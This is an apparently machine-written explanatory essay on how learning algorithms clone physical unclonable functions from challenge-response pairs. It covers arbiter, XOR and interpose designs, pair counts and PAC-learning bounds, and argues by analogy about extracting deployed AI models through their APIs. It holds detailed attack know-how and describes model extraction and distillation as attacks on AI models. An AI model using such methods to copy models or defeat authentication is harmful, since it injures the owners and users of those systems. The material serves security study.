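# Cloning physical unclonable functions from challenge-response pairs, as a precedent for copying AI models through their APIs

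## PUFs, models behind an API, and the argument from one to the other

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a component, usually a small circuit on a chip, that takes an input, called the challenge, and returns an output, called the response, which is often a single bit. The response depends on both the challenge and random variations from manufacturing. A second chip of the same design from the same production line therefore gives different responses to the same challenges, and not even the manufacturer can deliberately build one that matches the first. A challenge and the response it produced form a challenge-response pair. Engineers developed PUFs in the early 2000s so that cheap devices, such as bank cards and radio tags, could prove their identity, and so that chips could produce secret keys without storing them.

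PUFs turned out to be unclonable as physical objects, but the behaviour of many designs could be cloned. Learning algorithms trained on a modest sample of such a PUF's challenge-response pairs could predict most of its other responses, and a program that does this is nearly as useful to an attacker as a second chip. An AI model that a company runs on its own servers and sells access to looks rather similar from outside, because customers see its inputs and outputs but not its weights. One might therefore argue that the behaviour of such models will be copied too.

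### A secret that nobody has to store

Ordinary cryptography assumes that a device can keep a string of bits, its key, secret. In his MIT thesis, *Physical random functions*, Gassend starts by observing that this assumption often fails, and gives smartcards and cash machines as typical devices open to physical attack. The usual remedy is to store the key in memory that keeps its contents without power, and to guard that memory with circuitry that detects tampering. Herder, Yu and colleagues object in their 2014 tutorial, *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*, that this takes chip area and power, that the memory is often still vulnerable, and that the tamper detection must always be on.

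A PUF needs no stored key because it derives its secret from small manufacturing differences between chips. The time a signal takes to pass a given gate, for instance, varies slightly from one copy of a circuit to the next. Designers normally try to keep such differences from affecting a circuit's output, but a PUF's output depends on them. Someone who has the complete design therefore still can't make a duplicate. The secret exists in digital form only while the chip is running, and opening the chip to measure it tends to disturb the differences that produce it.

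The idea behind PUFs predates the chips. Herder and colleagues mention a Cold War proposal to spray reflective particles onto nuclear weapons, record the pattern of reflected light, and check it later to confirm a weapon's identity. The first PUF in the modern sense, from Ravikanth Pappu's group in 2001 and 2002, was also optical. A laser shone through a plastic token full of tiny glass spheres, and the response was the pattern that came out the other side. Rührmair and Holcomb (2014), in *PUFs at a Glance*, give Pappu's estimate of about ten billion independent challenge-response pairs for that token.

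*Silicon Physical Random Functions*, by Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, moved the idea onto ordinary chips in 2002. Most later work studies the arbiter PUF, a circuit in which two electrical signals race through a row of stages. Each bit of the challenge sets the signals' paths through one stage, and a component at the end (the arbiter) reports which signal arrived first. With 64 stages there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible challenges, about 18 quintillion. Trying them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

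### How a verifier recognises a chip

Rührmair and Holcomb use a bank card to explain identification. Before sending out the card, the bank applies many random challenges to the card's PUF and keeps the resulting pairs in a secret list. When the customer later puts the card into a cash machine, the bank sends the machine a few challenges from the list. The machine applies them to the PUF and returns the responses, and the bank accepts the card if they match its records. The bank then deletes those pairs from the list, since anyone listening on the line now has them too.

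The bank can't predict the PUF either. It knows only the pairs it measured, so it must keep a separate table for every card and refill the table when it runs low. Ferens, Dushku and Kosta (2025), in *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)*, a review of 222 papers, note that a verifier can instead store a software model of the PUF, and that a manufacturer may build that model from measurements inside the circuit, which an attacker wouldn't have. Such a model is sometimes convenient for the defender, but it becomes a security problem if somebody else can build one.

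The protocol also has to cope with noise. Changes in temperature, supply voltage and age shift the delays slightly, which flips some responses. The share that stays the same is the PUF's stability. In a radio-tag chip that Herder and colleagues describe, about 10 per cent of the bits in a 256-bit response changed when the same chip faced the same challenge again, while two different chips disagreed on about half. A verifier can therefore accept a response with a fair number of wrong bits and still reject other chips. This tolerance also helps an impostor, because a program that gets 90 per cent of the bits right does about as well as the genuine chip.

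### Strong, weak and controlled PUFs

The bank-card protocol needs a strong PUF, one with too many challenges for anyone to record every response, and with an open interface, so that whoever holds the device can apply any challenge and see the response. An open interface is safe only if known challenge-response pairs don't help predict unknown ones. Herder and colleagues include this in the definition of a strong PUF, requiring that an adversary who has seen the responses to a chosen set of challenges, whose size grows only polynomially with the challenge length, cannot predict the response to a new random challenge. Many circuits called "strong PUFs" do not meet this requirement.

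A weak PUF has few challenges, often just one, and its responses stay inside the chip because a single leaked pair may reveal the whole secret. "Weak" refers to the small number of challenges, not to the PUF's quality. The standard example is SRAM, a common kind of memory. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 according to tiny imbalances in its transistors, and the resulting pattern can serve as a key.

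A controlled PUF is a strong PUF with protective logic around its interface. *Controlled Physical Random Functions*, by Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, introduced it in 2002 as a PUF that outsiders can reach only through an algorithm physically bound to it. The logic might pass every response through a one-way hash, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so that outsiders never see the raw response. The term is now used more loosely. Ferens and colleagues count any PUF with added elements that make modelling harder as controlled, and by that definition about 65 per cent of the designs they surveyed are controlled, 26 per cent strong and 9 per cent weak. They attribute the shift to repeated vulnerabilities, which means that most of the field no longer trusts an unprotected interface.

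A modelling attack uses known challenge-response pairs to build a program that predicts a PUF's other responses. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues explain in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* why these attacks mainly threaten strong PUFs. Most strong PUFs run at a few megahertz and have an unprotected interface, so an attacker with brief physical access can collect many pairs. The genuine device also sends more of them unencrypted whenever it identifies itself. A weak PUF usually has no other responses to predict, and if a controlled PUF hashes its responses, the attacker would first have to probe signals inside the chip. Weak PUFs are not safer in general, since attackers have read out SRAM cells with lasers and have altered the cells of a second chip until it gave the same response as the first.

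Once a program predicts a strong PUF's responses well, the PUF's physical unclonability no longer helps, because the program is ordinary software that anyone can copy and pass on.

### Models behind an API

A trained AI model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does with any input. A deployed model is a trained model whose weights stay on the provider's servers while users reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send a request and get back a result. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which the provider charges by the query and the interface passes inputs and outputs without revealing the weights or the architecture (the layout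 of the model's computations). A query pair is one input and the output the model returned for it.

Model extraction means using pairs of queries and responses to recover a deployed model's weights, or to build another model that behaves like it. Zhao and colleagues list both goals, of which recovering the exact weights is the more ambitious. Cost and rate limits restrict the number of queries in either case. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, notes that the copy runs offline, where the provider's access controls and usage limits no longer apply, a concern PUF researchers would recognise.

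Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models, typically to get a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's ability. Distillation becomes a form of model extraction when the teacher is someone else's deployed model and the aim is to reproduce it.

Cloning a PUF and copying a model through its API have the same mathematical form. Rührmair and Sölter, in *PUF Modeling Attacks*, write a PUF as a function *F*(*w*, *C*) = *R*, where *C* is the challenge, *R* the response and *w* the hidden list of physical quantities, such as delays, that distinguishes one chip from another. Zhao and colleagues write a model as *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) = *y*, where *x* is the input, *y* the output and θ the weights. In each case the attacker assumes a general form for the function, collects input-output pairs, and looks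 for values of the hidden quantities that reproduce them.

### The argument

Spelled out, the inference from chips to AI models runs like this.

1. Learning algorithms predicted the responses of strong PUFs after seeing few of their challenge-response pairs.
2. This worked because (a) the attacker could collect enough pairs, (b) the PUF's function belonged to a family that an algorithm can learn from that many pairs, and (c) a good approximation served the attacker's purpose.
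3. A deployed model also meets conditions (a), (b) and (c).
4. So an outsider can clone a deployed model through its API.

Premise 1 is well documented, provided "few" means few compared with all possible pairs. Rührmair and Holcomb put the number of pairs usually required between several hundred and a few million, depending on the design.

The PUF literature supports the explanation in premise 2 fairly directly. According to Ferens and colleagues, success depends on an accurate model of the PUF, a suitable learning algorithm and enough training data, which covers (a) and (b). Condition (c) comes from the noise allowance in the identification protocol and from Rührmair and Sölter's remark that the values an algorithm finds need not equal the real ones, since many different lists of delays can produce almost the same behaviour. The cases where modelling failed also fit the explanation. A weak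 PUF keeps its responses inside the device, so (a) fails. A controlled PUF hashes its responses, and no known algorithm learns anything useful from the pairs an outsider then sees, so (b) fails. Optical PUFs had resisted every modelling attack as of 2014.

Conditions (a) and (b) are linked, because how many pairs are "enough" depends on the family of functions. PAC learning, the theory of what a learner can approximate from examples with feasible effort, treats the two together.

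The argument then depends almost entirely on premise 3. If somebody can collect enough pairs to learn a function, and an approximation will do, then that person can make a usable copy. That conclusion doesn't require the history of PUFs. The history does show that a function can be unsafe to expose even when its internals are out of reach and its inputs are too numerous to list. Both were true of the arbiter PUF, and it was still predictable.

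That result refutes an argument for safety, but it does not establish that deployed models are in danger. The standard description of a 64-stage arbiter PUF has 65 hidden numbers, which combine by simple addition. A large language model has billions of weights in many layers, so (b) could easily hold for the PUF and fail for the language model. Condition (a) also differs, because someone with a chip on the bench can query it for hours unobserved, whereas an API provider receives every query and can charge for it, log it or refuse it. For (c), a bank's protocol fixes how closely a clone must match the PUF. For an AI model, the required match depends on what the copy is for, and "clone" in the conclusion can mean anything from the same weights to a model that is about as good at one task.

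### Who has made the comparison

The fullest published comparison appears to be a short passage in Nakra, Wu and Wong's *SoK* (2024), a review of ways to authenticate products by the microscopic texture of paper, which works as a kind of optical PUF. Under the heading of surrogate models, they first describe attacks that learn a machine-learning system's behaviour from its input-output pairs. They then note that researchers have done much the same to arbiter PUFs, using methods as simple as logistic regression.

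They use the two kinds of attack together as grounds for thinking that paper fingerprints, which nobody had yet tried to model, might also be vulnerable. They do not make the argument above, that what happened to PUFs predicts what will happen to deployed models. They also caution that the representation learned in the PUF attacks may be an overfitted mapping, which matches the examples without capturing the underlying mechanism.

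Otherwise the argument seems to be mostly implicit. PUF researchers write about modelling attacks and machine-learning researchers write about model extraction, each with their own vocabulary. The four numbered steps are reconstructed from those two literatures, and no single author has defended them as a whole.

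## How learning algorithms cloned PUFs from challenge-response pairs

Researchers published the first modelling attacks on arbiter PUFs in 2004, two years after the first silicon PUF, and the attacks caused little alarm. According to *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels*, a later paper on physical attacks, PUF designers assumed that a simple non-linear addition to the circuit, such as an XOR gate, would stop such attacks. That looked right for some years because the early attacks covered only the plain arbiter PUF and its mildest variation, and nobody had measured how much data or computing time an attack on a larger circuit would take.

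In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues attacked five electrical designs and measured both. Rührmair and colleagues repeated the central experiments on real chips in an extended version published in 2013. Premise 1, that learning algorithms predicted the responses of strong PUFs from few of their challenge-response pairs, rests mainly on this work and on the later contest between designers and attackers.

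### The race as a weighted sum

In an arbiter PUF, each stage's challenge bit determines whether the two signals go straight or swap tracks. Because the two tracks are never identical, every stage changes the gap between the signals by a tiny amount. This amount is *a<sub>i</sub>* if stage *i* is straight and *b<sub>i</sub>* if it is crossed, and both values are fixed once the chip is made.

Let *D<sub>i</sub>* be the gap after stage *i*, meaning how far the signal on the lower track leads the one on the upper track. Then

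- *D<sub>i</sub>* = *D*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *a<sub>i</sub>* if the stage is straight, and
- *D<sub>i</sub>* = −*D*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *b<sub>i</sub>* if it is crossed.

The minus sign is there because a swap puts the leading signal on the other track. Following the race to the end, each stage's contribution keeps its size but changes sign once for every crossed stage that comes after it. The final gap is therefore a sum of fixed quantities, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and the challenge alone determines which. After collecting terms, a PUF with *k* stages has the gap

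*D* = *w*<sub>1</sub>Φ<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>Φ<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>k</sub>*Φ<sub>*k*</sub> + *w*<sub>*k*+1</sub>

Here Φ<sub>*i*</sub> is +1 if the number of crossed stages from stage *i* to the end is even, and −1 if it is odd. Anyone who knows the challenge can compute the Φs. The weights *w*, which combine the delays of neighbouring stages, are the chip's secret. The arbiter outputs only the sign of *D*, which is the one-bit response.

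PUF researchers call this the additive delay model. It reduces the 2*k* stage delays of a *k*-stage PUF to *k* + 1 weights, which is why a 64-stage PUF has 65 hidden numbers.

### Finding the plane

With the values Φ<sub>1</sub> to Φ<sub>*k*</sub> as coordinates, each challenge is a point in space, and the equation *D* = 0 describes a flat boundary. The boundary is a line with two coordinates, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, with 64. Challenges on one side of it give the response 1, and those on the other side give 0. Someone who finds the boundary, even approximately, can predict nearly all the responses.

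Each known pair narrows down where the boundary can be by ruling out every list of weights that would put that challenge on the wrong side. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PUF with only three weights. Knowing the responses to three challenges raises an attacker's chance of predicting a fourth correctly from 50 per cent, a random guess, to a little over 70 per cent.

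Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is well suited to the full-sized problem. It starts from arbitrary weights and computes the weighted sum for each known challenge. An S-shaped curve turns the sum into a probability, which is near one for a large positive sum, near zero for a large negative sum, and about a half for a sum close to zero. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the recorded responses more probable, and repeats. For a plain arbiter PUF, this search can't get stuck on a poor solution. Rührmair and colleagues also tried two other learning methods, and logistic regression did best.

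The scale of the weights stays unknown, since doubling every weight leaves every response unchanged, but a prediction doesn't need it.

### How many pairs it took

In their 2010 experiments, Rührmair and colleagues simulated PUFs by drawing the delays at random from a normal distribution and calculating responses with the additive delay model. They trained models on some of the challenge-response pairs and tested each model on 10,000 unseen challenges. For a 64-stage PUF, training on 640 pairs took a hundredth of a second on an ordinary desktop computer and gave 95 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent with 2,555 pairs and 99.9 per cent with 18,050. They chose 95 per cent as the lowest target because it is roughly the stability of a 64-stage arbiter PUF when the temperature varies by 45 degrees and the voltage by 2 per cent.

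From many such runs they fitted a rule for the number of pairs *N* needed to reach an error rate ε:

*N* ≈ 0.5 × (*k* + 1) / ε

For 64 stages and 5 per cent error, the rule gives 0.5 × 65 / 0.05 = 650 pairs, against 640 in the experiment. That is about one in every 28 quadrillion possible challenges, and a PUF that answers a million challenges a second would produce them in less than a millisecond. The rule is only an approximation, and for 99.9 per cent accuracy it predicts 32,500 pairs, nearly twice what the experiment took.

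The formula does not include the size of the challenge space. Going from 64 to 128 stages squares the number of possible challenges but only about doubles the pairs an attacker needs for 95 per cent accuracy, from 640 to 1,350. Designers had attributed the security of PUFs to the number of possible challenges, but that number turned out to have very little effect on security.

Simulated PUFs follow the additive delay model by construction, but real circuits might not. The 2013 paper tested this with more than four million pairs from silicon, taking 200,000 from each of ten arbiter PUFs on FPGAs (chips that a user can rewire after purchase) and ten on custom-made 45-nanometre chips. On both kinds of chip, 650 pairs gave over 95 per cent accuracy and 6,500 gave over 99 per cent, in under a second of training. The fitted rule for the number of pairs needed held down to an error of about 1 per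 cent. Below that, the number rose faster than the rule predicts, because small departures from the additive model and measurement errors began to matter.

Some of these models were more consistent than the chips. When the voltage changed by 5 per cent, about 95 per cent of the FPGA responses and 97 per cent of the custom-chip responses stayed the same, whereas the models reached 99 per cent. This was possible because Rührmair and colleagues collected their pairs at one steady temperature and took the majority of five measurements for each challenge. They argue that an attacker holding the chip could do the same.

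### XOR arbiter PUFs, and why data and computation are separate costs

The designers' main hope for resisting these attacks was the XOR arbiter PUF, which feeds the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1. The attacker sees only the combined bit. Flipping any one component's output flips that bit, so a single flat boundary in the original coordinates no longer separates the 1s from the 0s.

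With bits written as +1 and −1, the response is the sign of a product of weighted sums, one for each component. Multiplying out the product would restore a flat boundary, but in a space with about 83 million dimensions for six components of 64 stages. Rührmair and colleagues instead kept the product and fitted its 6 × 65 = 390 weights directly, using logistic regression with a curved boundary.

| Design (simulated) | Stages | Accuracy | Pairs | Training time on one processor core |
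|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter PUF | 64 | 99% | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds |
| 4-XOR | 64 | 99% | 12,000 | 3 minutes 42 seconds |
| 5-XOR | 64 | 99% | 80,000 | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 6-XOR | 64 | 99% | 200,000 | 31 hours |
| 4-XOR | 128 | 99% | 24,000 | 2 hours 52 minutes |
| 5-XOR | 128 | 99% | 500,000 | 16 hours 36 minutes |

The minimum number of pairs needed to determine the weights grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a PUF with six components needs about 50% more pairs than one with four. But at 64 stages, going from four components to six multiplied the training time by about 500.

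With enough pairs, very few lists of weights agree with all of them, but finding one of those lists can still take a lot of computation. Because the boundary is curved, logistic regression can settle on weights that fit the pairs badly and that no small adjustment improves, and it must then start again from a new random point. The expected number of restarts is roughly proportional to (*k* + 1)<sup>*l*</sup> / (*N* × *l*!), where *l* is the number of components, so each extra component multiplies it many times over.

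*N* is in the denominator, so extra pairs make each attempt more likely to succeed. An attacker can use more pairs to save time, which is why the pair counts in the table grow much faster than the minimum does.

Attacks on silicon PUFs gave similar results for up to five components, with 78,000 pairs and 18 to 39 minutes of training at 64 stages. The attack failed on six components with the data available, and Rührmair and colleagues estimated that it would have needed about 700,000 pairs. Logistic regression still worked when some training responses were randomly flipped, provided it had three to four times as many pairs. For a 4-XOR PUF with 128 stages, models trained on 200,000 pairs, a tenth of them wrong, still averaged about 94 per cent accuracy on clean test data.

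The longest run in the study was against the Lightweight Secure PUF, a relative of the XOR arbiter PUF that scrambles the challenge differently for each component. With five components and 128 stages, the attack took a million pairs and 267 days of computing time on a single core. The work divides easily among processors, so it would take a little over two days on the study's 120-core cluster.

### Feed-forward and ring-oscillator PUFs

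A feed-forward arbiter PUF has extra arbiters partway along the signal paths, and their outputs set some of the later switches. No smooth formula describes the result, so logistic regression fails except in simple cases. Rührmair and colleagues instead used evolution strategies, which generate many random candidate sets of delays, keep those that best reproduce the known pairs, vary them slightly, and repeat. With 50,000 pairs, the best of 40 runs was 97 to 99.5 per cent accurate on simulated PUFs with six to ten feed-forward loops. By comparison, real feed-forward PUFs with 64 stages and seven loops have a stability of about 90 per cent.

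A ring-oscillator PUF contains many small circuits that each oscillate at a slightly different frequency. A challenge selects two of them, and the response indicates which is faster. Predicting the responses requires only ranking the oscillators by speed, which is a sorting problem. For 1,024 oscillators, about 84,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough for 99 per cent accuracy, or about a sixth of the some 524,000 possible pairs. That share is far larger than for the arbiter PUF, so the number of pairs needed depends heavily on the design. The result doesn't apply to most proposed uses of ring oscillators, because outsiders can't see the responses.

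### Two hasty readings

Rührmair and colleagues ended the 2013 paper by warning against two conclusions that they thought readers might jump to.

The attacks do not show that all strong PUFs are insecure. An XOR arbiter PUF with eight components and 512 stages was beyond them, and manufacturers could build one. Other designs rely on different physics. One type contains so much independent randomness that known pairs carry no information about unknown ones, but it is slow to read and takes up a large area. Optical PUFs also looked promising.

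Designers cannot restore security simply by building larger PUFs, because a larger PUF is often less stable. Lengthening an RSA key, by contrast, makes attacks harder without introducing errors. Every component in an XOR arbiter PUF adds another chance for noise to flip the output, and both the instability and the attacker's training time grow exponentially with the number of components. Rührmair and colleagues knew of no setting that made the attack exponentially harder while reducing stability only modestly.

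Later simulations in *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) show how responses become less stable as components are added. At a noise level where 97 per cent of a single arbiter PUF's responses stayed constant over ten measurements, 86 per cent did so with five components and 66 per cent with fifteen.

Rührmair and colleagues saw lengthening the challenge as the only solution. It does not affect stability and, with eight components, it raises the attacker's effort roughly as the eighth power of the number of stages. They cautioned that better analysis might lower that exponent.

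### Noise as information

*The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (Becker, 2015) describes an attack on a commercial radio tag promoted for access control, payment, and protecting medicines and luxury goods from counterfeiting. Each tag contained a 64-stage arbiter PUF that processed four shuffled versions of a challenge and XORed the results. Four runs of the identification protocol, taking less than 200 milliseconds, provided enough challenge-response pairs to model the PUF with older learning methods. A card emulator costing under 25 dollars could then pass as the tag.

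For larger XOR arbiter PUFs, Becker introduced a new method that exploits noise in the responses. If the same challenge sometimes gives 0 and sometimes 1, the race inside at least one component must have been close. A single response depends only on which signal won each race, while the reliability of repeated responses depends on how close the races were. A close race in one component makes the combined output unreliable regardless of the others, so the reliability data contain a separate trace of each component. Becker's algorithm could therefore learn the components one at a time.

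This removed the steep growth in the resources an attack needed. The number of responses required now rose only in proportion to the number of components, and Becker recovered the individual components of 128-stage PUFs with up to sixteen components at about 99 per cent accuracy. He concluded that plain XOR arbiter PUFs are unsafe whatever their parameters. Rührmair and colleagues had treated instability as a limit on the designer, but it also gave the attacker useful data.

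Becker describes the earlier attacks as needing exponentially more pairs with each added component. According to the 2013 paper, training time grows steeply, while the minimum number of pairs grows linearly. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in practice attackers had been using extra pairs to reduce training time.

He also thought that designers underestimated how many challenge-response pairs an attacker could collect. Many published security analyses assumed fewer than a million, but his measurements on the tags suggested that billions were realistic.

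Designers can try to remove the noise by having each arbiter PUF take a majority vote over repeated races. Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proved that a feasible number of votes keeps the output stable however many arbiter PUFs are combined. This would resolve the conflict between complexity and stability, and they knew of no efficient attack on the resulting design.

In work that first appeared in 2023, Sayadi and colleagues compared the response to a challenge with the responses to closely related challenges, instead of repeating the same challenge. If many of these responses differ from the original, the race was close, and the attacker learns the size of the gap without relying on noise. Against a simulated, perfectly stable PUF with ten components, the method reached 93 per cent accuracy. An attack that used the same number of responses without this comparison did no better than guessing.

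They also report recovering the individual components of a sixteen-component PUF with about 94 per cent accuracy, and call the attack successful. But errors in the components accumulate when the XOR gate combines them. If the errors are independent, 94 per cent accuracy on each of the sixteen components makes the combined prediction right only about 56 per cent of the time, so the ten-component result is better evidence that the attack works.

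### The interpose PUF and neural networks

Other designers changed the structure. The interpose PUF (2018) has two layers of XOR arbiter PUFs. The first layer's response becomes an extra bit in the middle of the challenge to the second layer, so the attacker never sees the second layer's complete input. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2022) explain in *MLMSA* that Becker's method works because every component of an XOR arbiter PUF contributes equally to its unreliability. The components of the interpose PUF contribute unequally, and both Becker's method and logistic regression failed against it.

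Attackers broke the interpose PUF in 2020 by modelling its two layers separately. Against that attack, one with *x* components in the first layer and *y* in the second is about as secure as an ordinary XOR arbiter PUF with *x*/2 + *y* components. A feed-forward design from the same year, which mixed different loop patterns, went unbroken until 2024.

By then many attackers were using neural networks, which don't need an exact formula for the PUF. Wisiol, Thapaliya and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs*, compared and improved these attacks, modelling XOR, feed-forward and interpose PUFs faster and at larger sizes than earlier attacks had, with about a tenth of the pairs. But Gao and colleagues still list 30 million pairs for a 7-XOR PUF with 128 stages, and 650 million for a 64-stage interpose PUF with eleven components in each layer. An improved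 version of logistic regression needed up to 150 million pairs to reach 96 per cent accuracy on an 8-XOR PUF with 64 stages, 750 times as many as Rührmair and colleagues had used for six components.

Adding components therefore gave real protection against attacks that use only ordinary responses, and premise 1 is weaker for these designs than for the plain arbiter PUF. A hundred million pairs is a tiny fraction of 2<sup>64</sup>, but collecting them is much harder than collecting 650.

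Neural-network attacks also used prior knowledge of their targets. Fei and colleagues point out that attackers usually convert the challenge into the Φ values of the additive delay model before training, and adapt their method to the structure of the particular PUF. Ferens and colleagues add that neural networks handle non-linear designs better but generally need more data than logistic regression. Knowing the right family of functions still greatly reduces the number of pairs an attacker needs.

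Gao and colleagues trained one network on responses, reliability and power consumption together. They modelled a 128-stage PUF with thirty components within an hour on a personal computer. This result doesn't support premise 1, because measuring power requires equipment attached to the chip. Without the power data, the largest XOR arbiter PUF that their method consistently modelled had ten components, and it modelled one with twelve components in one of five attempts.

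### The contest in 2025 and 2026

Rührmair and colleagues expected the competition between PUF designers and attackers to converge, as it did for conventional ciphers, on designs that resist all known attacks. More than ten years later this had not clearly happened, and Ferens and colleagues, reviewing work up to the end of 2024, still describe an arms race.

Designers are still proposing fixes. Li and Zhuang (2024), in *Designing Short-Stage CDC-XPUFs*, give each component its own challenge and add a circuit that discards any response whose race was too close. The remaining responses are almost perfectly stable, which removes the unstable ones that Becker's method learns from. They also save power and chip area by using more components with fewer stages each. Wisiol, in a book largely about the insecurity of earlier designs, proposes a new one that withstands the known modelling attacks.

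Fei and colleagues argue that testing a new PUF against known attacks shows only how it fares against those attacks. Most of them target older circuits, and they may fail on a new one only because nobody has adapted them yet. The usual statistical tests don't help much either, since PUFs have passed standard randomness tests and then been broken by a modelling attack soon after publication. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), a review of hardware security, likewise treats resistance to modelling as something to measure directly rather than infer from the number of challenges.

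Fei and colleagues propose calculating how much known challenge-response pairs reveal about a PUF's other responses, instead of running trial attacks. They simulate over a million PUFs of a given design, group together those that gave identical responses to the challenges seen so far, and check how far each group agrees on new challenges. The more a group agrees, the more the known pairs reveal. For a 64-stage arbiter PUF, even one known pair measurably shifts the odds of the responses to other challenges, and a feed-forward loop reduces this shift but doesn't remove it. The method's advantage is that it doesn't depend on any particular learning algorithm. However, it measures only what the pairs reveal in principle, not how much computation is needed to predict responses from them. XOR arbiter PUFs got most of their protection from the difficulty of that computation.

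Some recent papers still rely on failed attacks to show that a PUF is secure. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) describes a reconfigurable circuit on which several learning algorithms memorised the training pairs almost perfectly but did barely better than chance on new ones. The paper presents this as strong evidence of security. Its comparison table lists attacks on XOR arbiter PUFs as only 70 to 85 per cent accurate, well below what the attacks of 2010 had achieved on PUFs with up to six components. The interpose PUF had also resisted the attacks its designers tried, but it was broken two years later.

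## Which functions can be learned from input-output pairs

Learning theorists try to prove that some algorithm can learn every function in a family from a feasible number of examples, or that no algorithm can. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a record of failed attacks. Whether a PUF or a deployed model meets condition (b) in the argument, that its function belongs to a learnable family, is a question of this kind.

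### Probably approximately correct

Suppose an unknown function *f* belongs to a known family, such as all arbiter PUFs with 64 stages. A learner receives random inputs from some fixed source, each with its value under *f*, and must produce a function *h* that predicts *f*. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, *h* may be wrong on a small share ε of inputs from that source, and the learner may fail to produce such an *h* with a small probability δ, since a random sample is sometimes unrepresentative. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner must have at least a 99 per cent chance of producing an *h* that is right on at least 95 per cent of inputs.

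An algorithm PAC-learns a family if it meets both limits for every function in the family and every choice of ε and δ, and if the examples and computing time it needs grow only polynomially as the inputs get longer and the limits get tighter. Theorists treat polynomial growth as feasible, which is a generous standard because it allows computing time to grow as the tenth power of the input length.

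Ganji, Tajik and Seifert (2015) applied this standard to PUFs in *PAC Learning of Arbiter PUFs*. They objected that earlier modelling attacks relied on trial and error, with no guarantee of the accuracy, the chance of success or the number of pairs required. Their algorithm provides guarantees for all three. It first makes the PUF's continuous quantities discrete, then treats the PUF as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states that reads challenges and accepts exactly those that give one of the two responses. The automaton's size grows only polynomially, so learning the PUF reduces to learning a fairly small machine.

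### Codebreaking as learning

Rivest's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (1991) calls machine learning and codebreaking "sister fields". A codebreaker usually knows the general system and lacks only the key. Each key picks out one decryption function from a known family, so finding the key from matching plain and encrypted texts means identifying an unknown function from its inputs and outputs. A codebreaker who can choose texts and have them encrypted is making what learning theorists call membership queries, in which the learner picks the input.

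In both cryptography and learning theory, the kind of access can determine whether an attacker or learner succeeds. Forging a signature in Rabin's scheme from public information alone is provably as hard as factoring a large number, but an attacker who can get the signer to sign specially constructed messages can find the factors and break the scheme. Rivest compares this with learning finite automata. Dana Angluin proved that a learner can identify any finite automaton exactly with a polynomial number of queries if it can choose inputs and also submit guesses and receive counterexamples. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of random examples is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm for it exists.

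Rivest also noted that codebreakers normally want the exact key, because the ciphers in use don't allow good approximations, whereas an approximate answer is often enough in machine learning. An arbiter PUF suits the approximate approach, because slightly wrong weights tilt the boundary only a little and change few responses.

Cryptography also provides proofs that some families can't be learned. If one-way functions exist, there are families of functions with short keys whose outputs no feasible test can distinguish from random, even when the tester chooses the inputs. Leslie Valiant concluded from this that no feasible algorithm can learn every function that polynomial-size circuits can compute, even approximately. Later, Kearns and Valiant, and Angluin and Kharitonov, proved similar results for much simpler families, assuming that problems such as factoring are hard.

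One of those families is the set of threshold circuits of some fixed depth. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and outputs whether the sum exceeds a limit. A plain arbiter PUF is a single threshold gate applied to the Φ values, and a threshold circuit is a simple kind of neural network. A single gate is easy to learn, but learning every circuit with a few layers of gates is infeasible under the cryptographic assumptions, even for a learner who chooses the inputs.

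### Four bounds for the same PUF

XOR arbiter PUFs, in which several threshold gates feed one XOR, lie between those two cases. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning-based Adversary Modeling for Hardware Systems* (Ganji, Amir and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers had drawn wrong conclusions about such circuits by overlooking how the inputs are distributed, whether the attacker picks them, and what form the learner's answer may take. It compares four bounds on the number of challenge-response pairs that suffice to learn them. In the table, *k* is the number of stages and *l* is the number of components. The formulas omit constant factors and the terms in δ.

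| Challenges | Learning method | Pairs that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from any distribution | Perceptron | (*k* + 1)<sup>*l*</sup> / ε<sup>3</sup> |
| Random, all equally likely | Unspecified | *l*(*k* + 1)(1 + ln(*lk* + *l*)) ln(1/ε) / ε |
| Random, all equally likely | Low-degree algorithm | *k* to a power of about *l*<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> |
| Chosen by the attacker | Algorithm for sparse polynomials | Polynomial in *k*, for about log *k* components |

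*Why Attackers Win*, a 2015 analysis by the same group, gives the bound for the Perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts its weights after each mistake. The bound is polynomial in *k* when the number of components is fixed. If that number grows like log *k*, the exponent grows too and the bound is no longer polynomial. PUF researchers paid close attention to that threshold, and at least one later design relied on it.

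The Perceptron bound is a poor guide to safety. For 64 stages, log *k* (to base 2) is six. With six components and 5 per cent error, the formula gives about 600 trillion pairs, but Rührmair and colleagues reached 1 per cent error on simulated PUFs of that size with 200,000 pairs. The bound is an upper limit on the number of pairs the Perceptron needs under the least favourable distribution of challenges. A large value means that the Perceptron has no useful guarantee, but other algorithms may still do well.

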